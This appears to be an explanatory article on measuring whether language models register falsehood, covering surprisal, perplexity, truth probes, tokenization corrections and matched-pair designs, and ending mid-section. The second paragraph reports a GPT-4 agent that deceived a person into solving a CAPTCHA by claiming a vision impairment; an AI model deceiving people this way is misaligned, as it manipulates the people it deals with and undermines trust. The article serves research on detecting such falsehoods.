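# Testing whether language models detect falsehood, using surprise and internal activations on matched true and false statements

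## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Tests of falsehood detection compare how the model processes a true statement and a matching false one, such as "The capital of Malta is Valletta" and "The capital of Malta is Brasília". Researchers record the probability the model gives each ending, or the numbers it computes internally as it processes the sentence. They then try to work out whether the difference is related to truth, because many other things could cause it.

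Detecting falsehood is useful in practice because models output falsehoods, sometimes even when they have the right information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep software out) by claiming to have a vision impairment. The lie was evident from the agent's working notes, which included a line about not revealing that it was a robot. A measurement on the model's probabilities or internal numbers would be useful where no such notes exist. It requires access that a chat window does not offer, so nearly all the experiments use models whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download.

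### Tokens and their probabilities

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Accurate Word Probability Estimation in Causal LLMs*, by Shi and Kondrak, gives the example of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, which splits "Shining" into "Sh" and "ining". Given some text, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one.

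Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of .44 as the next token, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To generate text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to .77.

Pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its information, trains it to predict the next token of existing text. The procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false, and a true ending doesn't automatically get a high probability. Shi and Kondrak report a probability of 0.2309 for "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is". The remaining probability, about three quarters, goes to other continuations, presumably including words like "a" and "located", which can begin true descriptions of Ottawa.

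### Surprisal and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability:

s = −log p

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal rises as the probability falls. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) gives the example that after "The capital of France is", "Tokyo" should have a higher surprisal than "Paris". Katz adds that calling a model "surprised" refers only to this information-theoretic measure and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

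Surprisal is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of .44, which gives a surprisal of 0.82 nats or 1.18 bits, and "that" has a probability of .08, which gives 2.53 nats or 3.64 bits.

Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, their surprisals add. The continuation "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77 = .34 and a surprisal of 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, here e^0.54, or about 1.7. This means the model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the same in either base, as long as the exponential and the logarithm use the same one.

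The two Malta sentences come from Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, a study of whether words that contradict an earlier sentence get higher surprisal. Their opening figure prints a surprisal of 0.16 for "Valletta" and 18.1 for "Brasília", with no text before the sentence. The paper defines surprisal as −log P and states no base, so the conversion back to probabilities has two possible results:

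| Ending | Printed surprisal | Probability, natural logarithm | Probability, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valletta | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Brasília | 18.1 | 1 in 73 million | 1 in 281,000 |

Most programming libraries use natural logarithms by default, so the smaller probabilities are probably the right ones, but this is a guess about the code. "Valletta" is more probable on either reading, by a factor of about 62 million or about 250,000. The figure also omits the name of its model. The study used four small open models of three to four billion parameters.

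### Activations, layers, probes and AUC

A model turns input text into output probabilities by passing each token through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations can carry information from the text before the token, so those over the last token of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark took the activations at layer 15 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, over the full stop that ends each statement.

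A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. For example, a model might have only two activations per token, with values of 2 and 1 at the end of a true sentence and −1 and 1 at the end of a false one. A probe could multiply the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then add the results, giving the sentences scores of 2 and −1. If a positive score counts as "true", the probe classifies both correctly. Real probes use thousands of activations and learn the multipliers from examples. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) applies logistic regression, a standard classifier of this type, to the final token of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". It trains on 70% of each dataset and tests on the other 30%.

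A probe's accuracy depends on the layer it is trained on. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes for true and false statements were most accurate in the models' middle layers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Katz mentions this among the known limits of probing.

The AUC is a common measure of how well surprisals or probe scores separate false statements from true ones. It is the chance that a random item of one class scores higher than a random item of the other. Suppose three false statements have surprisals of 18, 9 and 4, and three true ones have surprisals of 0.2, 3 and 6. The false statement has the higher surprisal in eight of the nine possible false-true pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a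 cut-off above which a statement counts as false.

### Four claims about one sentence

Someone who sees 18.1 beside "Brasília" may be tempted to conclude that the model has detected a falsehood. That conclusion runs together four different claims:

- The statement is false. This is a fact about Malta, and it would hold if no language model existed.
- The text is improbable. This concerns the statement's likelihood, the probability that a model gives it as text.
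- The model has stored the contrary fact, that the capital is Valletta. One can test this by asking. The four models in the study by Shi and colleagues produced the right capital for 88 to 98% of countries when the prompt was a plain question.
- The model carries a signal that marks the statement as false. Some quantity in its activations or outputs takes one value on false statements and another on true ones, and does so because of their truth.

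For the Brasília sentence all four may well hold together, which is why they are easy to confuse. Other sentences pull them apart.

A language model can assign a false statement a higher probability than true alternatives, even when it has stored the relevant fact. When Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-70B the words "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country to come next was "France", which makes the sentence false.

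A language model can assign a low probability to a true statement because it conflicts with the preceding text, even though the model's weights haven't changed. When Shi and colleagues put the false sentence "The capital of Malta is Brasília" before the true one, the surprisal of "Valletta" rose from 0.16 to 2.5. It rose to 12.8 when they wrote the falsehood as a reason ("Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore").

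A model can also have information that a statement is wrong even when its surprisal is low. Shi and colleagues gave Llama the text "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", and "kitchen" had the third-lowest surprisal as the next word, although it contradicts the first sentence. When they asked the same model whether the two sentences contradicted each other, it answered correctly. Their explanation is that word probabilities depend partly on how frequent words are and which words tend to occur together. Low surprisal is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot recognise an error.

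Finally, a signal that seems to mark falsehood may instead mark disagreement with what the model has stored, which can itself be wrong. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models further on false facts, then applied truth probes trained on other material to statements about those facts. The probes tended to classify statements that agreed with the false facts as true, strongly for multiple-choice answers and more moderately for chat transcripts. Even a real signal may therefore match the truth only as far as the training text was accurate.

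Storing a fact is also different from marking a statement that contradicts it. A printed almanac stores the fact that Valletta is the capital of Malta, but nothing in it changes when someone reads a false sentence aloud beside it. For a false statement to leave a mark, something has to connect it to the stored fact. Whether a language model does this when it merely processes a sentence, without being asked a question, has to be tested empirically.

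### Holding everything but truth fixed

A model's surprisals or activations would almost certainly differ between true and false sentences collected from the web, but the difference would be hard to interpret. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that natural text mixes truth up with style, topic and how often things occur in the training text. A probe trained on such sentences might learn to recognise the writing style of conspiracy websites instead of falsehood.

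The remedy is to use a matched pair, which is a true and a false statement that are otherwise as similar as possible. The Malta sentences share every word except the last. That last word, where the statements diverge, is the critical word. Since the two statements have the same structure and subject, neither can explain a change in signal between them.

One can check how well the true and false statements in a dataset are matched by training a classifier on their wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for the kind of true/false datasets that Marks and Tegmark used, and on most of them the classifier's accuracy was close to 0.5, the level of guessing. A probe that does much better on the same statements must be using something other than their wording.

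Linguists worked out this approach for grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats the probability of a sentence as the product of how probable its message is and whether the writer expressed it grammatically. An improbable message can outweigh the effect of grammar. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but a model might still assign it a higher probability than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", since people write about an unspecified "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A fair comparison therefore keeps the message nearly the same and changes only the grammar.

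Truth does not allow this. "The capital of Malta is Valletta" and "The capital of Malta is Brasília" are both grammatical, and they have to express different messages or they could not differ in truth. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, a grammatical sentence s with message m has a probability of roughly

P(s) ≈ P(m) × P(no error | m)

The chance of a grammatical slip is about the same for both Malta sentences, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other, leaving P(m) for Valletta over P(m) for Brasília. The whole gap of 17.9 between the printed surprisals then reflects how much more likely a text is to express one message than the other. Truth affects this gap indirectly, through what people write, since they mostly write that Malta's capital is Valletta because it is. The probability of the message, which a grammar test is designed to hold constant, therefore varies in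 a test of truth.

### Why a gap in surprise is not yet a signal of falsehood

Part of the gap arises because probabilities must sum to 1. If "Valletta" has a probability of 0.85, all other words share the remaining 0.15, so none can have a surprisal below 1.9 nats. This limit applies to "Brasília" and also to "a", which begins the true statement "The capital of Malta is a port". Ordinary patterns of word use can explain the rest of the increase to 18.1 nats, since "Brasília" often appears near "Brazil" and almost never after "the capital of Malta is".

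A model could produce both of Shi and colleagues' numbers from a strong association between Malta and Valletta, with no internal state that distinguishes false statements from true ones. A model that classified the statement as false could produce the same two numbers. The gap between them is decent evidence that the model has stored the right capital, but it doesn't show whether the model classified the statement as false.

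A signal that marks falsehood and an association between words make different predictions when "not" is added to a statement. "The capital of Malta is not Valletta" is false, and "The capital of Malta is not Brasília" is true, so a signal that marks falsehood must reverse. An association between Malta and Valletta would not be expected to reverse, and in the Paris example the most probable country after "not in" was still France.

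## Measuring surprise on true and false statements

The surprisals for "Valletta" and "Brasília" depend on the model, what text the researcher puts before the sentence, how they treat words that the model splits into pieces, and how they combine several surprisals into one score. The preceding text matters most, because it can change what the test measures.

### Choosing the context

Shi and colleagues used three contexts. In the first, the model gets the statement alone, so any expectation about Malta's capital has to come from its weights. In the second, a premise comes directly before the statement, as in "The capital of Malta is Valletta. The capital of Malta is Brasília." The third joins the premise and statement in a causal sentence, such as "Since the capital of Malta is Valletta, therefore the capital of Malta is Brasília".

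Surprisal is a clean test of stored knowledge only when the model sees the statement alone. If a premise comes first, surprisal also depends on whether the statement agrees with that premise, and a model can detect such agreement even for people and places that don't exist.

The program then runs the model once over the whole text. The tokens of the premise affect the probabilities in the statement, but their own surprisals don't count towards the score.

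### From tokens to words

If the critical word is a single token, its surprisal is available directly. Many names take several tokens, and researchers usually add up the surprisals of those tokens. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) and *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) independently showed that this sum gives wrong values for most current models.

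The error comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the front of the second one, so a token can show that a word has begun but not that it has ended. Shi and Kondrak give the example of "John", which has a probability of 0.0073 after "My name is". Part of that probability belongs to "Johnathan", because "athan" can follow as the next token with a probability of 0.0183.

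The overcount can be much larger. Shi and Kondrak suppose that a model gives the token "mat" a probability of 0.6 after "I was a", and that "ron" follows "mat" with a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the two gives "matron" a probability of 0.54. The words "mat" and "matron" then have a combined probability of 1.14, which is impossible because only one of them can come next.

Both research teams arrived at the same correction. If C is the text so far and w is the word,

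P(w | C) = P(tokens of w | C) × P(new word starts | C, w) / P(new word starts | C)

The probability that a new word starts is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a space. In the example, suppose that a new word is certain to start after "I was a" and after "matron". After "mat", the probability of a new word is at most 0.1, because "ron" has probability 0.9. The corrected probability of "mat" is then at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while "matron" stays at 0.54. The correction therefore makes "matron" at least nine times as probable as "mat", which had the higher probability before. Shi and colleagues found the same order with a real model, with corrected surprisals of 15.4 for "mat" and 13.8 for "matron".

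Without the correction, the surprisal missing from a word is added to the next word. Oh and Schuler give the example "I was a mat in France", where "ron" is a very probable continuation of "mat". This gives "in" a high surprisal that belongs to "mat", and a researcher who looks only at the critical word would miss it.

For matched pairs, the correction will often be small. The text before the critical word is the same in both statements, so the denominator cancels out of the comparison. The correction then depends only on the chance that a new word starts after each critical word, which differs much only when one of them could easily continue into a longer word. Pimentel and Meister applied the correction to two earlier analyses, one of human reading and one of how efficiently vocabularies are organised. The measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions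 held.

A word can also be split into tokens in more than one way. "Ottawa" is normally a single token, but a model could also produce it as "O", "tt" and "awa". Based on Shi and Kondrak's figures, the three-token version has a probability of about 1 in 90 million, compared with 0.2309 for the single token, so the effect of ignoring it is negligible here.

When a critical word has several tokens, some researchers use only the surprisal of the first, as in *When Context Misleads* (2026), a study of Dutch sentences containing words such as "again" and "too". This is simple, but it can't distinguish words that begin with the same token. Shi and Kondrak note that "K" may be the start of "Kelsey" or "Kari". A pair of statements that differed only in those names could therefore get identical scores.

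### From words to a score

Shi and colleagues computed surprisal only for content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). The Malta sentences have three of these, "capital", "Malta" and the name of the city. The paper compares three ways of combining them:

- The last content word. This suits the Malta sentences, where the critical word comes at the end.
- The maximum. It can find a critical word anywhere in the sentence, but it may also pick a word that has nothing to do with truth. If "Malta" had a surprisal of 5 in the true sentence, the score would be 5, even though "Valletta" has only 0.16.
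- The mean. It uses every word and so dilutes the critical one. The gap of 17.9 between "Brasília" and "Valletta" shrinks to about 6 when one divides it among three words.

They also tried a relative version of surprisal, which subtracts the surprisal of the most probable next word. In the earlier example, where "all" had a probability of .44 and "that" had .08, the relative surprisal of "that" is 2.53 − 0.82, or about 1.7 nats. This adjusts for places where no word is very probable. It made almost no difference in their experiments.

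A researcher can classify statements by picking a threshold score and labeling every statement above it as false, or as contradictory. The accuracy then depends on how well the threshold fits the dataset. The AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, but it still compares each false statement with true statements from other pairs, whose other words may be more or less surprising for unrelated reasons. With matched pairs, a researcher can instead compare each false statement only with its own partner. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the true statement has the lower surprisal.

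### Perplexity as a fact-checker

Two papers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried this kind of measurement on real claims early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020) proposed that a false claim combines words that rarely occur together in truthful text, so a model trained on truthful text should give it high perplexity. For example, after "5G communication transmits", their model gave "information" a probability of about 0.7 and "COVID-19" about 0.0002.

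They used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and predates the pandemic. For each claim, a search program retrieved three sentences of evidence from scientific articles or from material gathered by PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. They trained GPT-2 further on the evidence for all the claims, computed the perplexity of each claim, and labelled those above a threshold as false. The thresholds fell between 15 and 24.

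One test set had 142 scientific claims, of which 101 were false, and the other had 340 claims from PolitiFact, of which 263 were false. The method classified 75.4% of the scientific claims and 74.4% of the PolitiFact claims correctly. Because most of the claims were false, always answering "false" would score 71.1% and 77.4%, so the method's accuracy was four points above this baseline on the scientific claims and three points below it on the PolitiFact claims. On macro-F1, which gives the true and false classes equal weight, the method scored 69.8% and 58.8%, compared with about 42% and 44% for always answering "false".

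Shared wording probably explains part of this. The true claim "The main way the COVID-19 spreads is through respiratory droplets" had a perplexity of only 5.8, but the evidence included a sentence beginning "The main mode of COVID-19 transmission is via respiratory droplets". Lee and colleagues had expected true claims to share more terms with their evidence. Shared wording also caused errors. They report one on the false claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms, for which the top evidence was a sentence saying that nothing indicated this. A true claim about the company Oscar Health had an extremely high perplexity, which they attributed to the claim's odd sentence structure.

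The follow-up, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* by Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), placed the evidence in front of the claim instead of training on it, and used 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims to choose the threshold. Its introductory table gives perplexities from the smallest GPT-2. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" has a perplexity of 96.74 and "All dogs speak English fluently" has 328.23. These sentences have no words in common, so the difference could have many causes other than truth. A better comparison in the same table is "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases", which has a perplexity of 201.10. Changing one word roughly doubled the perplexity, adding about 0.73 nats of surprise per token. Even this difference may arise because "prevents the spread of" is a more common phrase than "helps the spread of".

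The test sets were an enlarged scientific set of 172 claims, the same 340 PolitiFact claims, and 6,666 claims from FEVER, a dataset that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives accuracies for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with a threshold chosen on 50 labelled claims:

| Test set | Always giving the commoner label | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 58.7% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
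| PolitiFact | 77.4% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| FEVER | 50.0% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

On FEVER, the evidence accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. On the scientific set, GPT-2's perplexities were enough to classify 73.4% of the claims correctly without evidence, even though the model came out before COVID-19 existed. General medical information may have helped with myths such as drinking bleach. The rest of the accuracy probably reflects differences in wording between popular myths and statements from health authorities, because the model couldn't have stored facts about COVID-19. When Lee and colleagues added negated versions of the scientific claims, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 (with two labelled claims) fell from 66.8% to 53.0%.

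### Surprisal and contradiction

Shi and colleagues presented their more systematic test at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. People seldom contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, so a model trained on their text should give contradictions a low probability, which means higher surprisal.

They used five datasets, each with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent cases:

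- SNLI consists of sentence pairs based on image captions, with labels from human annotators. "A child climbing a rock" and "An old woman sits on a rock" count as a contradiction. They drew 1,000 pairs for choosing a threshold and another 1,000 for testing.
- bAbI is a set of very simple generated stories about who is where. They made 120 pairs with four people and five places, such as "Daniel is in the bathroom" and "Daniel is in the bedroom".
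- Three sets came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They cover capitals, official languages and the companies that developed pieces of software. Each has 100 pairs on 50 subjects. To make a false statement, the team replaced the right answer with a random wrong one of the same type, and they kept only answers that were single words.

The models were Llama-3.2-3B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The main experiment used the causal context ("Since ..., therefore ...") and the mean surprisal of the content words. The threshold, chosen on SNLI alone, was 5 for Qwen and 4 for the other three. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by AUC:

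| Model | SNLI | bAbI | Capitals | Languages | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 50.1 / 0.475 | 45.0 / 0.527 | 50.0 / 0.533 | 50.0 / 0.494 | 50.0 / 0.517 |
| Llama | 62.4 / 0.667 | 59.2 / 0.625 | 97.0 / 1.000 | 91.0 / 1.000 | 97.0 / 1.000 |
| Llama-Instruct | 61.5 / 0.668 | 61.7 / 0.647 | 93.0 / 0.996 | 90.0 / 1.000 | 99.0 / 1.000 |
| Gemma | 63.6 / 0.691 | 54.2 / 0.561 | 97.0 / 1.000 | 85.0 / 1.000 | 83.0 / 1.000 |
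| Qwen | 64.3 / 0.696 | 72.5 / 0.869 | 99.0 / 0.981 | 99.0 / 1.000 | 100.0 / 1.000 |

The first row is a baseline that uses only the length of the statement. Its results stay close to chance, so length doesn't explain the results in the other rows. Gemma's result for software shows why the AUC is useful. Every contradictory statement had a higher score than every consistent one, but the accuracy was only 83% because the threshold was chosen on image captions and was wrong for software.

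In an SNLI sample where 31% of the pairs were contradictions, which is closer to their natural frequency, Qwen reached about 71% accuracy. That is only slightly better than the roughly 69% it would have scored by always answering "no contradiction". Its AUC was about 0.72.

On bAbI, three of the four models scored even lower, and Gemma's accuracy wasn't significantly better than chance. Besides the "kitchen" error described earlier, Llama gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal after a premise stating that John was not in the kitchen. Shi and colleagues attribute this to poor handling of negation, and add that models give higher probability to words that have just appeared.

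Taking the mean also hurt the bAbI results. Using only the last content word raises Llama's AUC from 0.62 to 0.82, Gemma's from 0.56 to 0.79 and Qwen's from 0.87 to 0.92. This is probably because some of the consistent pairs introduce a new person, as in "Daniel is in the garden" followed by "Mary is in the garden". "Mary" is unexpected but contradicts nothing, and her name weighs as much as the place in the mean. On SNLI, where the contradictory word can be anywhere, the mean does better than the last word.

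### What the near-perfect scores measure

The Wikidata results look like very strong evidence that surprisal detects false facts. However, the appendix of the paper prints examples of the pairs, and in the consistent cases the statement repeats the premise word for word. The model's input in the two conditions is therefore:

- "Since the capital of Malta is Valletta, therefore the capital of Malta is Valletta."
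- "Since the capital of Malta is Valletta, therefore the capital of Malta is Brasília."

A model could give "Valletta" a low surprisal here by copying it from a few words earlier, without having stored anything about Malta. An invented country with an invented capital might produce the same gap. Copying is a realistic explanation because models favour words from the preceding text, as Shi and colleagues say, and the length baseline can't rule it out. Copying helps much less on bAbI, where about two thirds of the consistent statements name a place that the premise doesn't mention, and the scores there were far from perfect.

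Presenting the statement alone does test stored knowledge, but Shi and colleagues report this condition less fully. They give no accuracy or AUC figures for it, only a curve of accuracy against threshold for Qwen on the capitals. They describe the accuracy as high, but reached at larger thresholds than with a premise. The larger thresholds make sense because "Malta" is itself unexpected when nothing has mentioned it. If a model assigned equal probability to 195 countries after "The capital of", the name would have a surprisal of 5.3 nats, which would raise the mean surprisal of both the true and the false statement.

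The curve supports the view that false capitals are more surprising even without a premise, but it covers only one model and one type of fact. Its best point also overstates how well the method would work in practice, where the threshold has to be chosen before seeing the answers. A separate check of what the models had stored found that they produced the right capital for 90 to 92% of countries when continuing "The capital of [country] is", but it didn't measure how surprisal differs between true and false statements.

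Shi and colleagues also swapped the premise and the statement in the capitals set, so the contradictory case has a false premise ("The capital of Malta is Brasília") and a true statement ("The capital of Malta is Valletta"). Qwen's accuracy fell in all three contexts, but it fell less in the causal sentence than for the statement alone or with the premise placed directly before it. Shi and colleagues conclude that stored facts interfere when a model should follow a false premise.

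The result for the statement alone has a simpler explanation: both cases now end with "The capital of Malta is Valletta". In the consistent case, the premise and statement are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. Without the premise, the two cases are the same text with opposite labels, so no threshold could classify more than half of them correctly, whatever the model had stored.

Interference is a more convincing explanation when the prompt includes the premise. After the false premise about Brasília, "Valletta" had a surprisal of only 2.5, which is a probability of 8% if the logarithm is natural. A model that only copied should give "Valletta" a far lower probability, since the preceding sentence has "Brasília" in that position. This single example is better evidence of stored knowledge than the near-perfect scores, because the stored fact and the preceding text support different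 answers.

### Asking the model outright

Instead of measuring how probable a statement is, one can put it in a question and measure the answer. The prompt contains the statement, asks whether it is true, and stops where the answer would begin. The program then reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Katz classifies an item as positive if "True" has the lower surprisal of the two. To get a score between 0 and 1, one can divide the probability of "True" by the sum of both:

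P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.3 and "False" has 0.1, P(True) is 0.75. The remaining 0.6 goes to other tokens and doesn't count.

This method has an advantage over surprisal because it measures the same words for every statement. "Brasília" may be improbable because it is a rare word or an unusual one to find near "Malta", but neither fact directly lowers the probability of "True". But the method has its own biases. A model may assign one answer a higher probability whatever the statement is. It may also divide its probability among variants such as "true", "TRUE" and "Yes", which Katz calls surface form competition. As precautions, Katz keeps the format consistent, matches the spaces that the tokenizer expects, and tries several answer formats. Katz also describes, but doesn't use, a correction that estimates the model's bias toward one answer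 from a prompt with no content.

The wording of the question matters too. When Shi and colleagues asked models about contradictions, "True" meant that the second sentence contradicted the first. A model that tends to answer "True" would therefore seem good at finding contradictions. If the prompt instead asked whether a statement was true, the same tendency would make the model seem bad at detecting false statements.

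Surprisal and direct answers can disagree in both directions. In the "kitchen" example, the false statement had low surprisal, but the model answered the direct question correctly. To answer the question, the model has to predict how the two sentences relate, while in the story it only has to predict a plausible next word, and "kitchen" is a common way to end "John is in the". Conversely, true statements that people rarely write, such as "The capital of Malta is a port", may have high surprisal, but a model with the right information could still answer "True".

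The "kitchen" example from Shi and colleagues shows that the two measures can disagree, but a single example can't show how often they do. Katz, summarising 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, says that models report higher confidence in correct answers, though the pattern is imperfect.

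## What a matched pair holds fixed

Shi and colleagues built the Malta pair in the simplest way, by replacing the object (the name at the end) with a wrong one of the same type. The two names can still differ in frequency, length and many other ways unrelated to truth. Two other designs remove some of these differences. A researcher can swap the objects of two facts, so that each name appears in one true statement and one false one, or keep all the words and change who does what to whom.

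### Replacing the object

The true and false answers have to be of the same type because "The capital of Malta is seven" would have a high surprisal in any model that predicts a place name there, whether or not it has stored the correct capital. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, also requires the two sentences to have the same subject and template and to differ in exactly one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It changes "star" to "planet" instead of adding "not" because an extra word adds tokens and shifts all the later ones out of alignment with the other sentence.

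A pair can reveal a signal of falsehood only if the model has stored the fact. To check this, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* has the model continue an unfinished sentence for up to eight tokens, using the most probable token each time, and counts the fact as known if the right answer appears. This gives a lower bound on the number of facts the model has stored, since it may continue the sentence in another way even when it has stored the fact.

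The main weakness of replacement is that the swapped words can differ in frequency. *What does Surprisal have to do with Information Status?* (2026) tested whether surprisal reflects how new or familiar a piece of information is in a text, and found that word frequency and part of speech predicted surprisal much better than information status did. Likewise, if the wrong answers in a dataset are mostly rarer names than the right ones, false statements will tend to have higher surprisal even in a model that has stored none of the facts. Drawing the wrong answers at random from the list of right answers balances frequency on average, but not within each pair.

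Researchers can try to measure the effect of frequency and subtract it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), which compares plausible and implausible events, estimates frequency as the logarithm of a word's count in Google's 2012 collection of phrases from books. Such counts only approximate how often the word occurred in the model's training text. Researchers can also use control pairs in which only frequency differs. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) uses 50 such pairs. Both sentences in each pair are grammatical and sensible, but one ends in a less common adjective and noun. In a test of truth, a control pair might be "Malta is an island country" and "Malta is an archipelago country". Both are true, so falsehood can't explain a gap in surprisal between them.

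### Exchanging objects between two facts

Exchanging the capitals in two facts removes the effect of frequency without anyone having to estimate it. For Malta and Brazil, this gives four statements: Malta with Valletta, Malta with Brasília, Brazil with Brasília and Brazil with Valletta. Each country and each capital appears once in a true statement and once in a false one.

To see why frequency cancels, call the words before the name the prefix x, and the name y. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the probability of the name after this prefix with its probability in general:

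pmi(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)]

It is positive if the prefix makes the name more probable and zero if the prefix makes no difference. The probability of the whole statement is P(x) × P(y | x), so its surprisal is

S(x, y) = −log P(x) − log P(y) − pmi(x, y)

The first part is the prefix term, which depends only on the words before the name. The object term, −log P(y), depends only on how common the name is. The fit term, −pmi(x, y), depends on how well the two go together. The four-cell contrast adds the surprisals of the false statements and subtracts those of the true ones:

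C = S(Malta, Brasília) + S(Brazil, Valletta) − S(Malta, Valletta) − S(Brazil, Brasília)

Each prefix term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each object term. They all cancel, which leaves

C = pmi(Malta, Valletta) + pmi(Brazil, Brasília) − pmi(Malta, Brasília) − pmi(Brazil, Valletta)

The following numbers are invented, in nats, and make Valletta the rarer name:

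| Statement | Prefix term | Object term | Fit term | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, Valletta (true) | 20 | 12 | −11 | 21 |
| Malta, Brasília (false) | 20 | 10 | +2 | 32 |
| Brazil, Brasília (true) | 17 | 10 | −9 | 18 |
| Brazil, Valletta (false) | 17 | 12 | +3 | 32 |

The contrast is 32 + 32 − 21 − 18 = 25. The fit terms alone give the same result, 2 + 3 + 11 + 9 = 25. If "Valletta" were 3 nats rarer and the fit terms stayed the same, the gap for Malta would shrink from 11 to 8 and the gap for Brazil would grow from 14 to 17, so the contrast would still be 25.

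If the model had stored neither fact and all four fit terms were zero, the statements about Malta would have surprisals of 32 (true) and 30 (false), and those about Brazil 27 (true) and 29 (false). The model would get the Brazil pair right and the Malta pair wrong because "Valletta" is the rarer name, which raises the surprisal of whichever statement contains it. Its pair accuracy would be 50% and its contrast 0, as they should be for a model without the facts. On a dataset with only the Brazil pair, the same model would have a pair accuracy of 100%.

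Rotating answers among three or more facts keeps object terms from biasing the average gap, but they can still bias pair accuracy. For example, suppose the object terms are 10 for "Brasília", 11 for "Canberra" and 12 for "Valletta", and the wrong answers are "Canberra" for Brazil, "Valletta" for Australia and "Brasília" for Malta. With zero fit, the gaps are +1, +1 and −2. They average to zero, but two of the three are positive, so pair accuracy is 67%. Only a direct swap between two facts guarantees 50% pair accuracy for a model that uses only frequency.

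### Crossed pairs in published tests

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), which tests everyday reasoning, probably has the closest published design. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. The ending "The piano is right of Ali" fits the left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" fits the right turn. A model gets half a point for each ending that is more probable after the matching context than after the other one. Each comparison keeps the ending fixed, so a common ending has no advantage.

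*Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) likewise keeps the measured words fixed and varies the text before them. For capitals, the equivalent is to compare the surprisal of "Valletta" after "The capital of Malta is" with its surprisal after "The capital of Brazil is". The name's frequency cancels, but the two prefixes may differ in how probable they make names in general. If a model gave more probability to "a" and "located" after the Brazil prefix, less would be left for names. Comparing two names after the same prefix removes this problem, but the names may then differ in frequency. The four-cell contrast removes both the prefix effect and the frequency effect.

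Word frequency can still affect how well a model does on an exchanged item, even though the design prevents the model from choosing an answer by its frequency. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models on 4,374 items. The best scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people and 0.5 for guessing. When they analysed word frequency, item length and subject matter together, models did better on items with more common words, possibly because they had learned more about those words. For capitals, a small contrast may therefore mean that the names are rare in the training text and the model never stored the fact.

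Like the gap for a single pair, a large contrast can come from association alone. Consider the prefixes "The former capital of Malta is" and "The former capital of Brazil is". Completing either one with "Valletta" or "Brasília" makes a false statement, but "Valletta" would probably still be less surprising after the Malta prefix than after the Brazil one, and "Brasília" the reverse. The contrast would then be positive even though all four statements are false. PMI measures any tendency of words to occur together, and a city being the country's present capital is only one reason they might.

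### Keeping the whole statement fixed

A different way to cancel frequency is to score one statement twice. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, put a description of factual statements before the claim, then a description of non-factual ones, and compare the claim's probability in the two conditions:

E(claim) = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | non-factual)

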